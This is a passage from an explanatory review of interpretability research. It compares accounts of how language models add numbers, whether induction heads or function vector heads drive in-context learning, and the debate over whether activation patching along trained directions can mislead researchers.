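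The model's mistakes fit the bag-of-heuristics account less well. If the model fails when too few neurons apply, the prompts it gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons, but in Llama3-8B they had more. Those neurons did give slightly less total support to the correct answer. This is consistent with the account, but almost any explanation of a wrong answer would predict it.

### Numbers on a helix

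Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B store a number as a point on a helix and add using a version of the Clock algorithm.

A helix combines a circle with a straight line, like a coiled spring. The nine terms of the proposed formula are the number a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. T is the period, the number of steps in one turn. For example, 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, and only the other parts of the helix separate them.

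Adding 36 and 59 means adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The answer is 95 or 195 |

With exact arithmetic, the circle with period 100 and the line would be enough to identify 95, since the line can rule out 195. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for the other. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum, over all four circles with equal weight, of the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the answer, as in the Clock formula. Then 95 scores 4 and 94 scores only 1.12. The runners-up are 85 and 105, with 3.81, because they match 95 on every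 circle except the one with period 100.

Of GPT-J's wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the step that turns the sum into logits rather than to forgotten carries, because answers ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to ten or more.

### How well the helix fits

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. To test the helix in GPT-J, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and inserted either the original first number's activations or a formula's approximation of them. They measured how far each patch raised the correct answer's logit:

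| What they inserted | Rise in the correct logit at the best layer |
|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 |
| The helix, with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variance | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations, more than a general-purpose summary of the same size. This is better evidence than explained variance because it measures what later layers use. In the controls, a helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no causal effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the rest.

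Another comparison shows that a good fit can be weak evidence for an explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997, and tried adding along the line. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

The helix does less well outside addition and subtraction. The general-purpose summary beat it on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0 for x, so GPT-J's representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix misses. The helix also covers only two-digit numbers. The representations jump at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take to mean that GPT-J stores three-digit numbers differently.

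In GPT-J, they found the following sequence:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits, with help from a few attention heads.

About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough for 80% of prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced these neurons' inputs with cosines and lines fitted to a, b and a + b, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

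They could not isolate the second step, in which two helices become one. They suppose that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm, but they measured only that the angles of a and b go in and the angle of a + b comes out, which is also true of the Pizza algorithm. Telling the two apart in the toy networks required measuring how the logits depend on a − b or on small changes to each embedding. The evidence that GPT-J adds angles on circles is therefore good, but it is not enough to show that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm.

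### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The third account comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit.

For 36 + 59, the last-digit pathway needs only the 6 and the 9, which give a last digit of 5. The total could then be 85, 95, 105 and so on. The approximate pathway has to pick out one of these, so its estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer. If it puts the total between 90 and 98, only 95 fits, and neither pathway has to carry a 1.

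This account uses a different method from the others. Most neurons in a language model have several unrelated functions, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model for the MLPs. It has 30 million features, artificial units that often respond to one recognisable concept. They then graphed how the active features affect each other and the answer on a single prompt. Error terms account for the difference between the replacement and the real model, and the attention patterns are taken from the real model and held fixed.

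The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test such hypotheses, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or insert groups of features in the real model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. Some agreement is guaranteed because they hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which forces the direct effects before that layer to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

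"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and describes its published examples, which are successes, as existence proofs. The addition result is therefore evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, but it doesn't show how often the model adds this way.

### Months, weekdays and hours

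Language models arrange months and weekdays in a circle, so questions about them are the closest match to the toy task. August is month 8, so finding the month six months after August means computing 8 + 6 modulo 12, which is 2, or February. A model could rotate 180 degrees from August's position at 240 degrees to February's at 60 degrees. It could also compute the ordinary sum 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

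Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, investigated which of these Llama-3.1-8B does. Their prompts covered months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and included 10,000 plain sums such as "6+8=". The model correctly answered 65.3% of the month questions, 71.4% of the weekday questions, 70.8% of the hour questions and 97.2% of the plain sums.

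They first looked for where the model does the calculation. For each task, they used distributed alignment search, with linear maps only, to find a few directions in the model's activations that carry the starting month, the offset or the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the directions for the starting month or day between two prompts changed the answer as expected in 93% to 99% of cases. After that MLP, they could no longer separate the inputs this way, but they could separate the answer. For plain addition, swapping either input worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

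The two hypotheses make different predictions about what the MLP writes. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" both lead to March. The MLP should write the same result for both if the model rotates around a circle of twelve months, but 3 and 15 if it adds first. To test this, Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into plain addition prompts. The model then gave the ordinary sum, such as 14 for "six months after August". Questions with the same answer month but different sums consistently produced different numbers, and the patch never made the model more likely to name a month.

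This is a direct test because it examines the intermediate values, where the hypotheses disagree. The expected number was the model's top answer in more than 60% of cases, including answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. In many of these, the model seems to add correctly but then fail to convert the sum to a month.

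The reverse experiment gave matching results. Patching "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". This worked at least 40% of the time on all three tasks. On the month task, it succeeded about as often as the intact model does on ordinary questions.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds place in these tasks because the sums are small. Both this suggestion and the extra hundreds fit a code made of circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. A neuron that favours answers between 10 and 20 would not also favour 114.

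Two other results count against the explanation that the model adds by rotating a circle of months. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the output month at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum appears in layer 18. The model also answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within 12, but only 55.0% when it went past December, whereas a rotation would treat both cases alike. The second result is less decisive, because the questions that wrap around also involve larger numbers.

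The evidence for ordinary addition comes mainly from months and hours, because weekdays fit less well. Patching weekdays into addition gave numbers consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But when Feucht and colleagues steered the model by changing the circles directly, the numbering that worked best started with Saturday as 0, making Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers weekdays.

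### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They scored how much each neuron's output direction overlaps with the directions that carry the answer to plain sums, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and selected the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that scored above 0.4. These included all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours, except one for hours.

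The table shows the effect of zeroing these neurons, or all the others in the layer, with the rest of the model intact. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | The 28 neurons zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
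| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. The neurons in a group push in different directions, but their combined output points to the sum on that circle, much as the neurons of a Pizza network combine to double an angle. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity.

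Some of these neurons also show how a language model could do the multiplication that the Clock requires. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons computed one number mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. In one neuron, the first number responds to hours that are multiples of five and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product can pick out sums such as 15 + 6 = 21, which also leave a remainder of 1. For plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mixed the two addends in both numbers, so this separation does not explain 36 + 59.

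The circles did not fully control the model either. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to steer the model's answers, and steering still failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

### Comparing the evidence

| Study | Models | Tasks | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, with numbers up to about 1,000 | Circuit faithfulness of 0.96; labels for 91% of important neurons |
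| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Addition of numbers from 0 to 99 | Helix recovers 86% of a patch's effect; fitted neurons give 75% of performance |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Individual prompts | Useful graphs for about a quarter of all prompts tried |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Addition of numbers from 1 to 100, months, weekdays and hours | Expected sum in over 60% of patches from months to addition |

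These figures can't be used to rank the accounts because they measure different things. The 0.96 is a score for a set of components, and it would be the same if the neurons in that set implemented a helix. The 86% describes how GPT-J represents one of the two inputs, before any addition happens. Feucht and colleagues' 60% comes from a test of the intermediate sum, which is the most relevant to how the model adds, but the test covers only one layer of one model.

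Both of the first two studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the heuristics and the helix cannot be reconciled by assigning them to different models. In their detailed analyses, however, Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on Llama3-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark on GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark also put an instruction before each sum because it improved accuracy, while Nikankin and colleagues used the sum alone.

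Kantamneni and Tegmark considered the heuristics account only for Llama. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They noted that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues had found in Llama3-8B looked unlike those in GPT-J, and concluded that Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because of its gated MLPs. The choice of periods may also have contributed to the weaker effect, because the helix formula omits periods 20 and 50, and Feucht and colleagues found circles with both periods in Llama-3.1-8B.

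Feucht and colleagues directly tested ordinary addition against modular addition. Both hypotheses involve circles, so the result does not help us choose between the helix and the heuristics. Their study also found that, among the 28 neurons, those with the same period wrote to the same circle, and the different groups wrote in directions at right angles to each other. There would be no reason for either pattern if the heuristics were unrelated, as Nikankin and colleagues describe them. The patterns therefore favour an organised code in Llama-3.1-8B, although the way the neurons were selected would have missed any that contribute to the answer in other directions.

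### Whether all the accounts could be true

Much of the disagreement arises because the two accounts describe different parts of what a neuron does. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues classified what activates the neurons and which answers they promote, so both can be right about a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is a cosine of the sum with period 10, as the helix account proposes, and the neuron fires only near the peak. If the cosine peaks at sums ending in 5, the neuron's activation looks like the heuristic "the sum ends in 5". Likewise, a period of 2 gives a test for odd or even.

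The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the helix in a similar way. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle with period 100 give an approximate size. If a researcher turned the period-10 circle to indicate 7 instead of 5, adjusted the circles with shorter periods to match, and left the rest alone, then under both accounts 36 + 59 would come out as 97. That experiment could show that the model uses a last-digit signal, but it would not distinguish between the accounts.

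The two accounts do make some different predictions. One of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons in Llama3-8B responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. If this response came from a circle with period 100, the neuron should also respond to results between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. If it responds only to the first range, it is a true range detector and the circles do not explain it. Testing whole sets of such neurons over sums of up to 1,000 would show how much of the bag of heuristics is periodic. Sums of two-digit numbers are a weaker test because they cover only two turns of that circle.

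Several mechanisms may also operate side by side. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models generally work this way, with parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability that complement, duplicate or override one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock could be one method among several. But coexistence needs its own evidence, because a weak account no longer makes predictions if anyone can defend it by assigning it to unexamined components. Supporting coexistence would take an experiment that disables one mechanism in a model and shows that the other still produces sums in its characteristic way.

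### What the toy networks predicted

The toy networks correctly predicted the representation. Numbers lie on circles in all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, and the models combine several circles so that answers nearly tied on one are clearly separated on another. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied also combine as the toy results would suggest, each pushing in its own direction. The prediction succeeded partly because the toy networks gave researchers the idea of fitting sines and cosines, but the shuffled-number control and the patching experiments show that the circles were more than a product of that choice.

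The periods that the language models use could not have been predicted from modular addition. A network trained modulo 59 or 113 uses a handful of frequencies that vary with the seed and have no special link to base 10. The language models use periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, which match the way people write numbers. The helix also includes a linear component, which modular addition does not need.

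The accounts also differ in which components combine the two numbers. In the Clock account of a one-layer transformer, attention multiplies the signals from the two numbers, whereas in GPT-J the attention heads mostly move the numbers to the last position and the MLPs combine them. A few heads in layers 15 to 18 carry the helices for a, b and a + b, so they may also help with the addition.

Extrapolating from the toy networks fails most clearly on months, weekdays and hours, where the toy result seemed most applicable. Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle, so the toy result would suggest that it adds by rotating that circle. At least for months and hours, it instead computes an ordinary sum and converts it later. The circular representation was therefore poor evidence that the model adds by rotation. But converting 14 to February is a reduction modulo 12, and Feucht and colleagues did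 not analyse how the later layers do it, so the month circle that appears in layers 22 to 25 may still play a part in that step.

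## Learning from examples in the prompt: induction heads or function vector heads

A capable language model usually continues "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late". It picks up the task from the examples, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and they call a prompt with a few worked examples a few-shot prompt.

There are two accounts of which attention heads let a model learn from examples in its prompt. In one, induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the other, function vector heads produce an output that encodes the task being demonstrated. As with the accounts of addition, these were hard to rank because the studies behind them measured different things. The difference was harder to notice here because both measures were called "in-context learning".

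### Copying a continuation and encoding a task

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position, so the position of the first "sat" also stores "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to that position and copies "sat". An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because its attention from one position to another depends only on the tokens at those two positions, not on the token before the one attended to.

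The copying rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers usually test for it with a random sequence, which the model can't predict from patterns it memorized in training. They repeat the sequence and check whether, during the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time.

Finding function vector heads takes an intervention. Researchers shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt, so that it might read "hot: short, tall: cold", which no longer demonstrates antonyms. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact antonym prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If it rises a lot, the head's average output must carry information about the task. Adding up the average outputs of the best heads gives a function vector. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, cites an earlier finding that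 inserting the antonym vector can make a model produce antonyms when the prompt contains no examples of them. (This is not the Wang who led the name-prediction study.)

The antonym prompt is difficult for the simplest version of the induction account to explain. The prompt ends with a colon, and the earlier colons came before "cold" and "short", so a head that only copied would promote those two wrong answers. The right answer, "late", doesn't appear in the prompt. Induction heads could explain this behaviour only if they do something more flexible than copying.

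### From two-layer models to large ones

Researchers first developed the induction account by working out the mechanism from the weights of simple transformers with two layers and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended it to transformers of any size. They proposed that induction heads in large models find something similar to the current token earlier in the text and raise the probability of something similar to what followed it. They hypothesized that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

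"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Loss is lower when a model predicts the next token better, so a high score means that the model predicts much better once it has read more. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor the heads. Changing the architecture so that a single head could use the preceding token made the jump appear in one-layer models as well.

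Ablation provided the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the score appeared to come from induction heads. The team had no ablations for their full-scale models, though, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
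| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In large models, they also looked for individual heads that did more than copy. Some heads that copied random sequences also helped translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines of text that followed the same template, placing about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines. These examples make loose matching plausible, but a few selected heads can't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

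Olsson and colleagues also warned that their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, because the mechanism behind the score could change after the jump even though the score stays constant.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both accounts on the same models. They used seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

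- **Induction score:** how much attention the head places on the correct earlier token in 1,000 random sequences, each consisting of 50 tokens and a repeat of them.
- **Function vector score:** how much the head's average output restores the right answer when the examples have shuffled answers, using 100 prompts per task with ten examples each.

They then mean-ablated the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring.

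Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. On its own, this second result would support the induction account.

Induction scores and function vector scores are correlated, which makes the effects of the two kinds of head difficult to separate. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by one score and the top 2% by the other had no members in common, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing a large number of induction heads also removes some function vector heads.

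To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed the best induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function vector heads still reduced it greatly. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the gap widened with model size, so studying only small models would have been misleading about larger ones.

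The comparison is somewhat biased towards function vector heads. Their score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. Heads chosen because they help with some few-shot tasks are likely to help with others. Testing on separate tasks shows that the effect generalises, but it does not remove this bias.

The control also counts heads that score high on both measures as function vector heads, so it can't show whether copying contributes to what those heads do. It does show that induction heads without a strong function vector role matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models.

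### One name for two measures

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations using the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The induction account had relied mainly on this loss difference and the function vector account on the earlier measure, so both had evidence behind them.

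Olsson and colleagues had already distinguished the two measures in 2022 and chosen the loss difference because it did not depend on a particular set of tasks. They expected the general loss to correlate, on average, with performance on specific tasks.

The loss difference can be a poor measure of how well a model uses its prompt. For example, a model whose loss falls from 3.0 at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th scores 0.4, while one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.7 scores only 0.3, even though it predicts better at both points. Olsson and colleagues' own results showed signs of this problem. After the jump, a two-layer model scored about the same as one with 13 billion parameters, although larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. Ablating most of the other heads even seemed to raise the score. The team attributed this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more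 tokens for the context to help with.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication on newly trained models. The largest were three versions of a 3-billion-parameter design with 36 layers: an ordinary transformer, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating some of them during training, and one that applied a block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the loss difference.

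They also measured the damage at each token position after ablating 9% of the heads, which helps to explain the reversal. The damage from removing function vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. An ablation that raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token doesn't change the score, because the score is the difference between those two losses, even though the model is worse at both positions.

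In the ordinary transformer, removing function vector heads hurt predictions more than removing induction heads did, even for later tokens. The loss difference nevertheless made induction heads look more important. During training, few-shot performance improved, but the loss difference shrank because the models' early predictions improved more than their later ones.

When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, the other two versions relied more on induction heads than the ordinary transformer did, including for few-shot tasks. The balance between the two mechanisms may depend on how a model is built. But the researchers trained each version only once, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the random seed.

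### Heads that change type during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had high induction scores early on, and those scores fell as their function vector scores rose. They found no head that changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

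This fits the warning that the mechanism might change while the loss difference stays constant. Induction heads may also play a role, because few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time they appeared, well before function vector heads appeared.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about the change. One is that a head performs induction first, then replaces it once it develops a more effective mechanism. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training. The other is that the heads that seem to change type do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because their attention is spread over more uses. In that case, function vector heads without an induction role should matter less, but removing them did substantial damage.

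They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. If the stepping-stone conjecture is right, function vector heads should develop poorly or late. Ablating induction heads in a finished model can't test this, since the model may have needed them during training to learn a mechanism that works without them afterward.

### Later evidence for each side

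Some later studies find induction heads essential, but on tasks closer to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on synthetic token sequences. Setting all the induction heads to zero reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance and severely impaired the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's findings, because predicting the next token of a structured sequence is a different task from giving an antonym.

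Ablating only the highest-scoring heads may also lead us to underestimate the induction mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested how well a model copied a repeated block of random tokens. Five heads identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of the gain from repetition. The paper attributes the rest to related heads that have almost no effect when removed one at a time. If the same is true in few-shot tasks, removing the top induction heads could leave much of the mechanism in place. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

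Function vector heads also differ from one another. In three Pythia models, Wang examined heads that were sensitive to the answers given in the examples. The models saw pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule and had to label a new pair. Some heads supported the right label and others suppressed it, and removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both left the log-odds almost unchanged, so a researcher who only removed all the heads together would have concluded that they had no effect.

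The models were not very good at these tasks. In that case, accuracy on a choice between two labels rose only from 54.6% to 61.4%. Wang selected heads differently from Yin and Steinhardt, who ranked them by how much they helped, so Yin and Steinhardt's groups probably included fewer suppressing heads. Even so, one group that suppressed the right answer on a rule task supported it on antonyms, so a head's average score over many tasks may not describe its role in any one of them.

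### What counts as an induction head

Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their literal copying of random tokens, but their hypothesis was about looser pattern completion. Yin and Steinhardt's results are evidence against the claim that heads that copy random tokens are responsible for most few-shot learning in larger models. The results don't show whether function vector heads complete patterns at a more abstract level.

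Several researchers now describe heads that would fit that description. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy concepts spanning several tokens. It also cites work that calls function vector heads "symbolic induction heads", on the grounds that they perform induction over abstract variables.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the model has to infer that it should add 1 to the usual answer. The researchers found a group of heads that together write "add 1" at the equals sign, each contributing a different part. They call the mechanism function induction because its structure resembles that of induction heads, but it carries forward a function instead of a token. Such a head might not count as an induction head when scored on repeated random tokens, so we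 can't tell from that score alone whether few-shot learning is a form of induction.

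## Directions in activation space and the controls they need

A function vector is one example of a common kind of explanation, in which a model stores a variable along a single direction in its activations. To support such a claim, researchers change an activation only along that direction and check whether the output changes as it would if the variable had changed. The check can succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction.

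### Patching along a direction

A component's activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A direction is a vector of length 1. Patching along a direction moves the point along it until its position in that direction is the same as on another input.

Suppose a component has two units and the proposed direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). To get an activation's position along v, multiply the matching coordinates and add. If the activation on "The Louvre is in" is (5, 2.5), its position is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. If the activation on "The Colosseum is in" is (4, −3), its position is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Patching from the first prompt into the second adds the difference, 5, times v:

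(4, −3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1)

The new point's position along v is 5, as on the Louvre prompt, and its position at right angles to v has not changed. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the natural conclusion is that v represents the landmark's city.

Researchers rarely know v in advance, so they often find it with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction during training until the patch changes the output in the intended way. But the point (7, 1) matches neither of the original activations, and the model might never produce a similar activation on a real prompt.

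### How a patch can switch on an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this training can find directions that play no part in the model's normal computation. A patch along a direction can succeed only if the activation's position along it differs between the two inputs and changing that position can change the output. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. The first can come from a causally disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output. The second can come from a dormant part, which hardly varies between real inputs but would affect the output if something moved it.

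Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is 2 × h2 + h3. The signal travels through h3, while h1 is disconnected and h2 is dormant. The table shows the results of patching values from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

| What the researcher patches | Units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
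| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two inputs differ by 2.83 along it, so the patch adds 2 to both h1 and h2. This difference comes entirely from h1, and h2 is always 0 in normal use. The output still becomes 5, the same as when the researcher patches the unit that actually carries the signal.

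Transformers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. Suppose two components communicate a variable through the residual stream, and an unrelated MLP sits between them. The MLP's neurons take input from the stream, so their activations change with the variable. Some combination of those neurons can also push the stream in the direction the later component responds to. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most MLPs of this kind.

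### The test in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for one in the name-prediction task. The variable is whether the repeated name comes first or second at the start of the sentence, which the S-Inhibition heads pass to the Name Movers. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little.

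They then split each direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, and patched along each part separately. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so there they counted a direction as connected only if the three Name Movers respond to it. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference and the share of patches that made the model predict the wrong name. A fall of 100% means that the patch removes the model's preference for the right name.

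| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

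The MLP results resemble those of the three-unit network. The trained direction has a large effect, which mostly disappears when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most changes where the Name Movers attend is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

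Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the strongest evidence against treating the MLP direction as part of the model's mechanism, since a similar effect appears when the MLP has learned nothing.

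They saw the same pattern with facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the patch stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also showed that these patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output weights. Earlier work had found that ROME succeeds even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. If an edit can work by activating a dormant path, its success is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

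### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the study of permutation networks.) They mainly argue that the test can reject a direction that both sides accept. In the three-unit network, the direction of h3 is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching with the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h3 is an illusion too.

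That calculation uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it gives (0, 0.89, 0.45). The patch then adds 1.6 to h2 and 0.8 to h3, and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the difference they found.

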